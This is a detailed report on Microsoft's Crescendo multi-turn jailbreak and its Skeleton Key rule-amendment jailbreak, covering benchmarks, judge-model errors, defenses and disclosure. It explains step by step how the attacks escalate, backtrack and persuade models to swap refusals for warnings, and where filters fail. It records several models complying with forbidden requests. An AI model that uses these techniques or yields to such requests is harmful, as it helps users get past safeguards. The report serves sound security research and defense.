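# Microsoft's Crescendo and Skeleton Key jailbreak research and the defenses that followed

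## Jailbreaks and the defenses in place before April 2024

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Users have traded jailbreaks on social media since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In 2024 researchers at Microsoft described two more. In Crescendo, published in April, the attacker leads a model to forbidden material over several harmless-looking turns of conversation. In Skeleton Key, published in June, the attacker asks a model to amend its own rules so that it gives a warning instead of refusing. Both target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Researchers call an attack single-turn if it takes one message, and multi-turn if it spreads over several messages and replies in one conversation. Most of the defenses that companies had built by early 2024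 were designed for single-turn attacks.

### Why a model can know something and refuse to say it

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, including chemistry, military history, propaganda and profanity. Developers then train it to follow instructions and add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Safety training changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place, so a model can refuse a request that it has the knowledge to answer. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the paper that introduced Crescendo, describes jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Microsoft's April 2024 blog post on the attack gives examples that range in seriousness from an assistant that talks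 like a pirate to one that gives detailed instructions for illegal acts.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation of why safety training is so easy to bypass. It proposes two ways the training fails. The first is "competing objectives". A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can phrase a request so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The second is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may have learned to read an encoding or a rare language without ever having practiced refusal in it.

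Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two principles and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming (exercises in which testers attack a system to find its flaws) and 317 more that GPT-4 had generated. The attacks worked on all 32 and on more than 96% of the requests overall. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy, so the figures show how often the models failed to refuse but show little about how much harm the answers could do. The models are now very old, but the explanation is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two failures and tests mismatched generalization again, with attacks that combine several techniques.

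In all of these cases the attacker is the user. In other attacks, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an unsuspecting user asks an AI system to process. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In Microsoft's example, a malicious email makes an assistant search the user's mailbox for password-reset messages and send their contents to the attacker. The user is the victim, and the remedy is to help the model tell data from instructions. From here on, this report covers attacks by the user, which include both Crescendo and Skeleton Key.

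### The layers of defense

A commercial chatbot of early 2024 typically had four layers of defense: safety training, a system message, an input filter and an output filter. These layers differed in how much of the conversation they could use.

Safety training has the most context to work with because it acts inside the model, which generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. In principle, a model could learn to refuse based on a pattern that builds up over ten turns. It will do so reliably only if its training included such patterns, and according to Russinovich and colleagues, earlier work on mitigations had concentrated on single-turn attacks.

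The system message contains the application developer's instructions, which the model receives before the user's messages. It might limit an assistant to banking questions or tell it to refuse requests for violent content. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI*, from March 2024, reported that even small changes to a system message can significantly affect an application's safety, and said Microsoft would provide customers with ready-made templates. But a system message works only to the extent that the model follows it, and the user also gives the model instructions.

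Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a version from later in 2024, describes the filters in Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers run OpenAI's models. Classifiers check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade any they find as safe, low, medium or high. The four categories do not include misinformation. If a prompt is graded too severe, the request fails with an error. If a reply is, the service withholds it or cuts it short. Another classifier, which is optional, checks for jailbreak attempts. When the filtering system is down, requests go through unfiltered.

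The output filter has the advantage of examining the model's text however the user elicited it, but it can still fail. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point in *HarmBench* to earlier work showing that a jailbroken model can help its user evade the filter, for instance by encoding its answer, so they recommend combining filters with defenses inside the model.

By default, Azure's input filter checked only the latest user message for harmful content and jailbreak attempts, and Microsoft still documents that default in 2026. If such a filter scores each message for harm and blocks any that exceed a threshold, a conversation passes as long as every message stays below the threshold, even if the messages are harmful together. The design assumes that a person with a harmful aim will reveal it in at least one message, as someone who types out a forbidden request does. But whether a message such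 as "make it longer" is harmless depends on what "it" refers to, which is in an earlier turn and may be something the model wrote. Microsoft acknowledged in its April post that the individual prompts of a Crescendo attack posed no threat on their own and that keywords were not enough to detect them.

### The attacks already known

The assumption was reasonable given the attacks defenders had seen. Role-play prompts, of which "DAN" (Do Anything Now) is the best known, tell the model to play a character with no restrictions. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced optimized suffixes, which are strings that a search algorithm tunes until appending one to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. In automatic prompt rewriting, as in the method called PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rephrases the request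 based on the target's replies. Many-shot prompts put a hundred or more examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the real request.

These attacks are now outdated, and some were already becoming less effective by April 2024. Surveys cited by Russinovich and colleagues found that developers had patched most, but not all, of the jailbreaks circulating online. Optimized suffixes mostly required access to a model's internals, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4. All four methods deliver the decisive text in a single message, which often contains something recognizably hostile. Once defenders know of such an attack, an input filter can be fairly effective against it.

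### How researchers measure success

To compare attacks or defenses, researchers need a set of tasks that a safe model should refuse. Zou and colleagues built one called AdvBench to test their suffixes. Many later papers, including the Crescendo paper, use a subset of 50 tasks that avoids its near-duplicates. HarmBench, released in February 2024, is larger and more carefully designed. It has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 involving images, with 100 set aside for development and 410 for testing. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses and found that no attack or defense worked in every case. They also found that the length of the replies could change measured success by up to 30% under the scoring methods then common, so they fixed the length.

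Someone then has to decide whether each reply counts as a successful attack. Human experts are the standard judges, but a study can produce thousands of replies. The oldest shortcut is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count a success when none appears. Researchers increasingly use a judge model, a language model that decides from the task and the reply whether the attack succeeded.

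The scoring method can determine a jailbreak's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 AdvBench requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three open models. Phrase matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a judge model counted 4 (2.7%). They found that 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring from one model only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help with the request.

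Judge models also make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels on two collections of replies. HarmBench's classifier, itself a fine-tuned language model, matched the human labels 88.3% of the time on the collection that included refusals. On the harder collection, which excludes refusals and includes replies to Crescendo attacks, more than a third of the replies that the weakest judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. Judges can also miss successes. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge and found that its output sometimes acknowledged that a reply had completed the task but did not count it as a success because the content broke GPT-4's safety rules.

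Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft, give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Set α to zero and the reported rate equals FPR, so a judge with a 5% false positive rate will report 5% success against a model that never gave in. Equal accuracy does not make comparisons safe either. In one of their examples two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates come out at 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions.

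Jailbreak success can be measured per attempt or per task. The average success rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. The any-success rate, which the Crescendo paper calls the binary rate, is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. If three of ten attempts at a single task succeed, the average success rate is 30% and the any-success rate is 100%.

A jailbreak's success rate per attempt and its success rate over several attempts are both correct measures, but they diverge quickly as attempts add up. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. That is 97% for ten attempts at p = 30%, and 98% for 392 attempts at p = 1%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison, critiqued by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one method scored 89% with the best of 392 responses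 per task and its rival scored 31% with a single response. The number of tries may explain more of that gap than the methods do.

An attacker may not need a jailbreak to get a high any-success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 AdvBench requests to an older Llama 2 model 100 times without changing the wording. Their judge model found at least one success for half of the requests, though some of the outputs were incoherent. The any-success rate, reported with the number of attempts, is the relevant measure for a company worried about a patient attacker who can retry for free. The average rate better indicates how much work an attack takes.

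### Microsoft's tools and the practice of disclosure

By the spring of 2024, Microsoft had tools for both attacking and defending generative AI systems. On 22 February, Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, an open-source program for testing these systems. Its red team had assembled the program from scripts dating back to 2022. A tester supplies a target system and a set of harmful prompts or templates. PyRIT sends a prompt, scores the reply with a classifier or a language model, and can use the score to compose the next message. It also keeps a record of the exchange. In one exercise on a Copilot assistant, the team generated and scored several thousand prompts in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft presented PyRIT as an aid to human testers, not a replacement for them. PyRIT could already run multi-turn attacks when it was released, while Azure's input filter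 was checking one user message at a time.

Prompt Shields is an input filter for attacks on the model's instructions. Microsoft announced it under that name in late March 2024. It combined an existing detector for user jailbreaks, available since November 2023 as "jailbreak risk detection", with a new detector for instructions hidden in documents. Shao (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*, dates general availability to September. Microsoft lists four classes of user attack that the shield recognizes: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations pasted into a prompt, role-play and encoded text, all of which are visible within a single message.

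Microsoft did not present the shields as a complete solution. In *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, Davalos (2024) quotes Sarah Bird, the company's chief product officer for responsible AI, who said "You can't rely on the model alone" and called jailbreaks "an inherent weakness of the model technology".

That view fits poorly with how security researchers normally handle a flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the affected companies privately and gives them time to act before publishing it. Wei and colleagues did something close to this in 2023, when they sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic and left the wording of their strongest attacks out of the paper. In ordinary software, the waiting period usually ends with a patch that removes the flaw. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so there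 are more companies to notify, and if Bird is right, no patch will remove the underlying weakness. In the meantime, a company can adjust its filters and train its next model on examples of the attack.

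## Crescendo, published in April 2024

Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft posted the first version of their Crescendo paper on 2 April 2024. Russinovich is chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The three revised the paper in September 2024 and February 2025 and presented it in August 2025 at USENIX Security, an academic conference on computer security.

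The April version described the attack, the profanity experiment, a set of manual tests, and Crescendomation, a program that automates the attack. It compared Crescendo only with asking for the forbidden material outright. Revisions added comparisons with earlier jailbreaks on the same tasks and results for Llama 3. Only the final version included tests against two defenses.

### How the conversation escalates

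The attacker opens with a general question about the subject that anyone might ask. Each later message picks out something in the model's reply and asks for a little more, perhaps a summary, an example or a change of format. Wherever possible, the attacker refers to the model's own text with a word such as "it" or "that" and avoids stating the goal. By the last step the model has already written most of what the attacker wants, and the final request only joins pieces together or adjusts the tone. The attacker can repeat that adjustment until satisfied. According to Russinovich and colleagues, most tasks need fewer than five messages.

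If the model refuses, the attacker backtracks by replacing the refused message with a different one. This removes the refusal from the conversation, so it doesn't affect the model's next reply. In 2024, users could do this on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites by editing an earlier message.

Russinovich and colleagues explain the attack by language models' tendency to continue patterns and to give particular weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. If a model has already complied five times in a conversation, complying a sixth time continues the pattern. This resembles the "competing objectives" that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, except that the pressure against refusing comes from the model's earlier replies rather than from a cleverly phrased instruction. The paper also compares the attack to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who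 agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison is only an analogy, because psychologists usually explain the human effect by a wish to be consistent, and the paper's results can be explained without assuming that models have one.

### The profanity experiment

Russinovich and colleagues tested their explanation on Llama 2 70B. Meta had published the model's weights, which lets researchers see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They chose a mild goal, getting the model to swear.

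In their first test, which involved no conversation, the researchers gave the model a friendly sentence addressed to a man named Frank, started the next sentence with "You", and measured the probability that a swear word would follow. The probability rose as they added angrier sentences to the context. This is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because swearing is more likely in an angry scene, and any model trained on human writing would learn this with or without safety training.

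The more informative test used a real three-message Crescendo conversation. The user asks for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of the f-word, and then for a paragraph "using it". Llama 2 usually began refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant replies with "Sure", so Russinovich and colleagues treated the probability that the first token was "Sure" as the probability of success. They left out or reworded parts of the conversation to see how this probability changed.

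| Earlier requests in the conversation | Request the model answers next | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | History of the f-word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity | History of the f-word | 99.99% |
| History of the f-word | A paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of profanity, history of the f-word | A paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| History of profanity, history of the f-word | A paragraph using "the f-word" | Under 1% |

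The general question about profanity asks for nothing objectionable, but without it the model would probably refuse to give the history of the word, and even if it gave the history, it would probably refuse to write the paragraph.

The paper's explanation fits the last two rows less well. In both, the model has already written the same two histories, and the user wants the same paragraph. Only the wording of the request differs, and naming the word cuts the probability from 99.9% to under 1%. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, a shorter account for a general computing audience, conclude that the model "is conditioned by the conversation". But if the accumulated text had simply overridden the model's safety training, the request that named the word should have worked too. In this example, the attack needed both a prepared conversation and a request that did not name the word. Safety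 training seems to have remained active throughout and to have been triggered mostly by the words in the latest message, which is also the part Azure's input filter checked by default.

Russinovich and colleagues then examined the reply that came just before the request for a paragraph. They supplied it to the model one sentence at a time and measured the probability of success after each addition. The probability generally rose as the reply grew, and the fourth sentence raised it most. It still reached 100% when they deleted that sentence, and removing other influential sentences gave much the same result, so no single sentence was responsible. The probability fell, however, when a sentence indicated what kind of material was involved, for instance by acknowledging that the f-word is controversial. That may be part of why backtracking helps, since a refusal left in the conversation would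 be a much stronger reminder.

These figures are probabilities of a reply's first token, and a reply can turn evasive or comply whether it starts with "Sure" or "I". They also come from one model, one mild task and one set of wordings, so 99.9% is not an estimate of how often Crescendo works. The differences between rows are still useful because they are too large to be an artifact of the measure. Later researchers have tested the explanation on other models and more serious tasks.

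### Tests by hand

For their main tests, Russinovich and colleagues wrote 15 tasks that break AI companies' published rules. The tasks range from a profane rant about inflation and a blog post calling climate change a hoax to recipes for illegal drugs and a toxin. They ran Crescendo by hand on ten of the tasks against ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), two versions of Gemini, Claude 2, Claude 3 and Llama 2 70B, and later Llama 3 70B. They made up to four attempts per task and used backtracking in most of them. When a website had no edit function, they started a new conversation.

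The attack succeeded with nearly every combination of task and system. In two cases it got past Gemini Pro's safety training and the model produced the forbidden text, but an output filter on the Gemini website caught it. The researchers confirmed this by repeating the attack through Google's programming interface (API), which did not use that filter.

The researchers also extended the attack by having a model tailor a text to readers in a particular city and by running a second Crescendo in the same conversation, which added copyrighted quotations to a text the model should never have written. After a successful attack, ChatGPT and Gemini, which could generate images, would both illustrate the result with pictures they refused to make when asked directly.

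These tests show that a skilled person could get past all of the systems. They are much weaker evidence of how often an attempt works, because the testers had invented the attack and could try each task four times.

### Crescendomation as a measuring instrument

Crescendomation replaces the human attacker with a language model (GPT-4 in the paper), so researchers can repeat the attack hundreds of times under fixed conditions. The attacker model receives the task, a description of the technique and examples of successful conversations. It then writes an opening question, which the program sends to the target model.

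A judge model first checks whether the target refused or a filter intervened. If so, the program backtracks by deleting the question from the target's conversation. It keeps the question in the attacker model's records, marked as refused, so that the attacker model can learn from the failure. The program can backtrack up to ten times in a run.

If the target answers, another judge model decides whether the reply accomplishes the task, scores it from 0 to 100 and explains the decision. GPT-4 was also the judge. Because it sometimes rejected real successes on safety grounds, a secondary judge reads the explanation and can reverse the verdict. The attacker model uses the scores and a summary of the reply to write the next question. A run lasts up to ten rounds, and the researchers made ten independent runs for each task.

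A run counts as a success if the judges accept at least one reply in it, so even the average success rate reflects the best of up to ten replies per run. The any-success rate then takes the best of ten runs, or up to 100 replies per task. Counting a run by its best reply also gives the judges more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistook 2% of failed replies for successes, independently each time, it would report success in about 18% of ten-reply runs in which every reply failed. The real effect is probably smaller, since the early replies in a run are too innocuous to be mistaken for successes.

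The researchers inspected the highest-scoring replies themselves, which guards against false successes among the best results but does not correct the averages. They also found that, on one sexual-content task, the judge had rejected at least three of Claude 3's replies that humans considered successful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a similar problem with the version of Crescendo in PyRIT, Microsoft's testing toolkit. The judge models did not always apply that study's definition of success, so its researchers carried out five key attacks by hand.

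Russinovich and colleagues also scored the replies with two commercial moderation services, Google's Perspective API and Azure's content filter. The results show why such services cannot replace a judge. The judge gave full marks to a climate-denial post by GPT-4, but Azure's filter, which has no category for misinformation, scored all of GPT-4's replies on that task 0 on its scale of 0 to 7. Llama 2 70B never completed the extremist manifesto task, according to the judge, but at least one of its replies reached Azure's maximum score for violence.

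Each of the 15 original tasks succeeded against GPT-4 in at least two of ten runs, and several misinformation tasks succeeded every time. Gemini Pro was weaker, with every task succeeding in at least 60% of runs and nine succeeding in all of them. Claude 3 refused all but one of the tasks when asked directly, but Crescendomation succeeded at least once on each of them. Llama 2 70B refused every direct request, and Crescendomation never succeeded on two of the tasks. Llama 2 7B, a tenth the size, resisted about as well.

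The direct requests are an important baseline because some of these tasks hardly needed a jailbreak. GPT-4 performed several when simply asked, and Gemini Pro performed four. High success rates on those tasks are therefore weak evidence of Crescendo's effectiveness. Tasks such as the drug recipe, which GPT-4 always refused when asked directly, provide stronger evidence.

Russinovich and colleagues also sent the questions that had worked on one model, unchanged, to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Many of the questions referred to replies the new target had never written, but most tasks still worked at least some of the time, and a misinformation task reached a 90% success rate on both models. On two of the harder tasks, the reused questions almost never worked. An attacker can therefore reuse old conversations for easy goals but has to adapt to the target for difficult ones. This adaptation also makes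 it harder for defenders to block Crescendo by collecting examples of it.

### Comparison with other jailbreaks

The revised paper compares Crescendomation with four other methods on the 50-task subset of AdvBench. PAIR and many-shot prompting are single-turn, while Contextual Interaction Attack and Chain of Attack are multi-turn methods from the same period. The table gives average success rates, with any-success rates in parentheses.

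| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% (98%) | 82.6% (100%) |
| PAIR | 40.0% (76%) | 33.0% (80%) |
| Many-shot | 37.0% (86%) | 35.4% (88%) |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% (82%) | 42.4% (92%) |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% (22%) | 24.0% (24%) |

Crescendo has the highest rate in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. The paper's abstract says that it achieved "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4". Many readers would take this to mean percentage points, and on that reading it is too high: the lead in average success rate is 16 points over PAIR and 34 over Chain of Attack. The published range comes from dividing those gaps by Crescendo's own rate. For PAIR, that is

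(56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 = 29%.

"Higher than PAIR" normally means the lead divided by PAIR's rate, which gives 41%. The same calculation for Chain of Attack gives 155%. The headline figures therefore overstate the lead in percentage points and understate it in relative terms. The abstract's range for Gemini Pro, 49 to 71%, uses the same method as the headline figures and corresponds to a lead of 40 to 59 percentage points.

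Crescendo's lead is smaller when measured by any-success rate. Against GPT-4, it worked at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks, compared with 43 for many-shot prompting, so someone who could retry freely would have gained only six tasks by switching to Crescendo. The two measures also rank the other attacks differently. PAIR has a higher average success rate than many-shot prompting, but its any-success rate is ten points lower because its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks.

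The comparison also depends on how the researchers ran the rival methods. They ran the others ten times per task but did not do this for Chain of Attack, so its average and any-success rates are identical, and its any-success rate is not comparable with theirs. They built their own version of many-shot prompting, so its rate depends partly on how well they built it. Still, the results suggest that spreading an attack over several turns is not enough to explain Crescendo's success, because on GPT-4 both of the other multi-turn methods had lower average rates than the single-turn ones. Crescendo's advantage must come at least partly from how it uses the turns, or from the feedback and backtracking built into Crescendomation.

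Russinovich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 tasks drawn at random from HarmBench, again with GPT-4 as the target. They chose many-shot prompting as the strongest rival overall, although PAIR had a slightly higher average against GPT-4 on AdvBench. Crescendo had an average success rate of 63.2%, compared with 38.9% for many-shot prompting, and succeeded at least once on 91% of tasks, compared with 70%. The 24-point lead in average success is larger than the one on AdvBench, and it is better evidence because it comes from a broader set of tasks that the researchers had not written. They then completed by hand the nine tasks that the automated attack had failed. These manual successes suggest that the automated rates understate what a skilled person could do, though a person can spend far more effort on each of nine known failures than the program did.

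### Tests against two reminder defenses

The final version tests Crescendomation against two defenses that add text to the user's messages. Self-Reminder, introduced in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023), adds a reminder to answer responsibly. Goal Prioritization adds an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness. Neither requires retraining, so an application developer could adopt them immediately.

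Goal Prioritization had looked very effective against older attacks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, reported that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%. When they trained Llama 2 13B with the same priority, the rate fell from 71.0% to 6.6%.

Both defenses lowered Crescendomation's success rate on some tasks, but the attack still worked in many cases, especially when the researchers allowed it more rounds or more backtracking. This partial effect is consistent with the sentence-by-sentence experiment, in which a passing reminder that the word was controversial made the model less likely to comply. But a reminder to refuse harmful requests is of little use when the current request is to rephrase a paragraph. If the reminder causes a refusal, the attacker can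 delete it and try a milder step. Russinovich and Salem wrote in 2025 that they knew of no defense against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters. The Crescendo paper also suggests cleaning the training data and training models on Crescendo conversations, but does not test either.

### What the rates depend on

GPT-4 was the attacker and the judge in every test, and also the target in some. Its safety training sometimes made it refuse to write an attack, which lowered the measured rates, and a different attacker model could have done better or worse. The rates therefore apply to Crescendomation with GPT-4 in control and a limit of ten rounds and ten backtracks. They also depend on the target keeping the conversation history and the attacker being able to edit it. Crescendo could not build on earlier replies if a service handled every message separately, but such a service would be of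 little use as a chatbot.

The tested models have changed even more since then. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, the Claude 3 model in these tests, in March 2024 and has since retired it, although paying subscribers can still use it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced in November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model. The 56.2% and 82.6% figures describe GPT-4 and Gemini Pro as they were when the researchers tested them, and can't be assumed to apply to the models that companies sell now.

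## Microsoft's defenses, Skeleton Key and disclosure, April to June 2024

On 11 April 2024, nine days after the Crescendo paper appeared, Microsoft published a blog post on how it was protecting its own products from the attack. Its standard defense against single-turn jailbreaks combined a system message with a prompt filter. The filter missed Crescendo because it checked each message separately. The model was also poor at stopping the attack, since each request followed naturally from the model's last reply and asked for only a little more.

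### A filter that reads the whole conversation

Microsoft responded with a "multiturn prompt filter", an input filter that examines the conversation so far as well as the latest message. The filter therefore receives a request such as "make it longer" together with the text that "it" refers to. According to Microsoft, giving its existing detectors this larger context "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo", even without improving them. If so, the detectors could already recognize the harmful pattern but had been receiving too little of the conversation.

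The post doesn't support this with figures for Crescendo's success rate before and after the change, or for the share of ordinary conversations that the new filter blocked by mistake. The share blocked by mistake matters because a filter can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything. A student who asks about the history of homemade weapons and then about how people made them may produce a conversation that looks much like an attack. The post does include figures for another defense, Spotlighting, which marks text from outside documents so that a model can tell it from instructions. Microsoft reported that Spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks hidden in documents from more than 20% to below what the company could detect. Later researchers provided the evidence on the multi-turn filter.

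Microsoft also described an "AI Watchdog", a separate AI system trained on examples of attacks. SC Media's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method* reported that it checks both inputs and outputs. Microsoft kept it separate so that malicious instructions to the chatbot would not influence it. Separation could also help against Crescendo, which contains no such instructions, because the attack builds on replies that the target model has already written. The watchdog has written none of them, so it has no pattern of compliance to continue. However, it still reads text that the attacker helped to produce, and an attacker who knew about it could try to mislead it too. Microsoft's post includes no test of either possibility.

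The company also updated the models behind its Copilot assistants. Microsoft wrote in another post, on 4 June, that its safety filters now handled its example of a Crescendo attack but that AI models were still susceptible. The protection was therefore mostly outside the model. Customers building on Azure could not assume they had all of it, because Azure's input filter still checked only the latest user message by default.

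### Remedies proposed in the Crescendo paper

Russinovich and colleagues discussed broader remedies, such as removing harmful material from the training data. This would weaken every kind of jailbreak because the model would have less harmful material to reproduce. But some material would slip through, and retraining existing models from scratch can be prohibitively expensive. Misinformation is harder to address because developers cannot simply filter it out.

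Developers could also add Crescendo conversations to safety training, using Crescendomation to generate them for many tasks. But each message in the attack depends on the target's last reply, so a fixed collection of conversations with one model only partly represents what an attacker would send to another. Developers would therefore have to rerun the attack against each new model.

Input and output filters can protect models that are already in use. An attacker can evade them by having the model swap characters, such as "$" for "s", and filters also have trouble recognizing misinformation. The final version of the paper advises designers of output filters to assume that the model can produce forbidden content, rather than try to reproduce the jailbreak that elicits it. This simplifies filtering, because the filter has to recognize harmful text but not every way of eliciting it.

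### How Skeleton Key works

Russinovich found Skeleton Key largely by accident. In *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, he recalled trying Meta's new Llama 3 model one Sunday evening and asking about its system message. The model replied that it had none but mentioned its safety guidelines. He asked whether it could modify them, and it agreed.

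Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, published on 26 June, describes the attack. The attacker asks the model to add a rule rather than drop its existing ones. Under the new rule, the model answers every request and attaches a warning where it would otherwise have refused. Some models are more likely to accept the rule if the attacker also makes a claim about the setting, for instance that the users are researchers with safety training. If the attack works, the model confirms that it has updated its guidelines and then complies.

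After a successful Skeleton Key attack, the user can ask for forbidden material directly. In the profanity experiment, the final request failed if it named the f-word, but after Skeleton Key that same request would work. The user can also move from one forbidden subject to another, whereas Crescendo has to approach each goal gradually.

Microsoft did not test why the attack works, but it fits the "competing objectives" explanation from 2023. A rule about adding warnings resembles a safety measure, so agreeing to it may conflict less with safety training than obeying an order to ignore all rules.

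Microsoft calls Skeleton Key a multi-turn attack, but it is much easier to filter than Crescendo. One message asks the model to change its rules, and later messages are openly harmful, so a filter that checks each message separately has at least two chances to catch it. Microsoft also designed Prompt Shields to recognize attempts to change a system's rules.

### Seven models and one exception

In April and May 2024, Microsoft found that Skeleton Key worked on seven models:

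- Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct
- Google's Gemini Pro
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo
- OpenAI's GPT-4o
- Mistral Large
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus
- Cohere's Command R+

The requests covered subjects such as explosives, bioweapons, self-harm, racism, drugs and political content. Microsoft reported that all seven models "complied fully and without censorship", adding only the warning.

This shows that the weakness was common, but not how reliably anyone could exploit it. The post gives no success rates and does not state how many prompts the researchers sent or how they judged the replies, so a model that complied on the first attempt would look the same as one that complied on the twentieth. The post also does not compare the attack with direct requests, a serious gap because Gemini Pro had performed some of the Crescendo tasks when simply asked. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unchanged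 requests as many attempts as the attack gets and keeping the results for each request, so that readers can see where the attack adds successes.

There is little independent evidence from the time. After Microsoft's announcement, TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked* described trying the technique on two chatbots. Gemini gave instructions for a firebomb and ChatGPT refused. One request to each is too few to tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, ChatGPT was running a more resistant model, or the result was chance.

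GPT-4 was the exception in Microsoft's own tests. It resisted the request to change its rules when the request came in a user message, but not when it came in the system message. Most applications do not let users write the system message, but anyone with direct access to the API can. Microsoft concluded that separating system messages from user requests made it harder for attackers to override GPT-4's behavior.

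That reading is reasonable because the source of the request seems to have decided the outcome. It suggests that AI companies could train models to rank instructions by source, so that a user cannot cancel a rule set by the application's developer. But OpenAI might instead have trained GPT-4 to refuse this kind of request in user messages without covering system messages. In the podcast, Russinovich said that during early testing of GPT-4 his colleagues found new jailbreaks every few days and shared them with OpenAI. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, was among the seven that failed, so whatever protected GPT-4 did not reliably carry over to it.

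Ranking instructions would probably do less against Crescendo. A request to summarize or rephrase the model's last reply does not openly challenge any rule, so it gives the model no obvious conflict to resolve in the developer's favor.

### The four recommended layers

In the June post, Microsoft advised customers to use four layers of protection. Three were the usual input filter, output filter and system message, which should tell the model to resist attempts to undermine its safety instructions. The fourth was abuse monitoring, in which a separate AI system looks for repeated content or behavior that suggests misuse.

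Azure turned on Prompt Shields by default for models it hosted as a service from its model catalog, and Microsoft recommended the strictest filter setting.

The system message looks like the weakest of these layers against Skeleton Key, because Microsoft's diagram of the attack shows the user's prompt overriding it. Adding an instruction to resist such attempts will help only if the model prioritizes it over the user's request, as GPT-4 may have done. The output filter is more promising because it checks the reply itself. The warning might make a harmful reply easier to spot, at least until attackers ask for a different label. Abuse monitoring looks for recurring behavior, so it is better suited to stopping a persistent attacker than to blocking the first harmful reply.

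Microsoft's June list does not include the filter it had promoted in April, which reads the whole conversation. Defending against Skeleton Key hardly requires that filter, but a customer who used the June list as a general guide and left Azure's input filter at its default setting would have depended mainly on the output filter to stop Crescendo.

### What other companies knew, and when

Microsoft reported both attacks to other AI companies before publishing its main account of each, but much more is public about the Crescendo disclosure. Russinovich and colleagues state that they notified OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, confirmed receipt, and supplied manual examples and Crescendomation. They gave the companies three months to develop mitigations. None complained or asked for a delay, and one unnamed company worked with them to improve its filters.

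Russinovich and Salem wrote in 2025 that the notice came three months "before publication". The first version of the paper went online on 2 April 2024, which would put the notice in early January. That is possible but leaves little time, since Russinovich said in the podcast that he spent the Christmas holidays trying Crescendo by hand on the major models, and that Salem developed Crescendomation after joining the project. The companies may have received an early report in January and Crescendomation later. The three months may instead have ended with a later event, such as the submission to USENIX Security. The paper gives no date for the notice, and the ethics statement in an earlier version does not mention three months.

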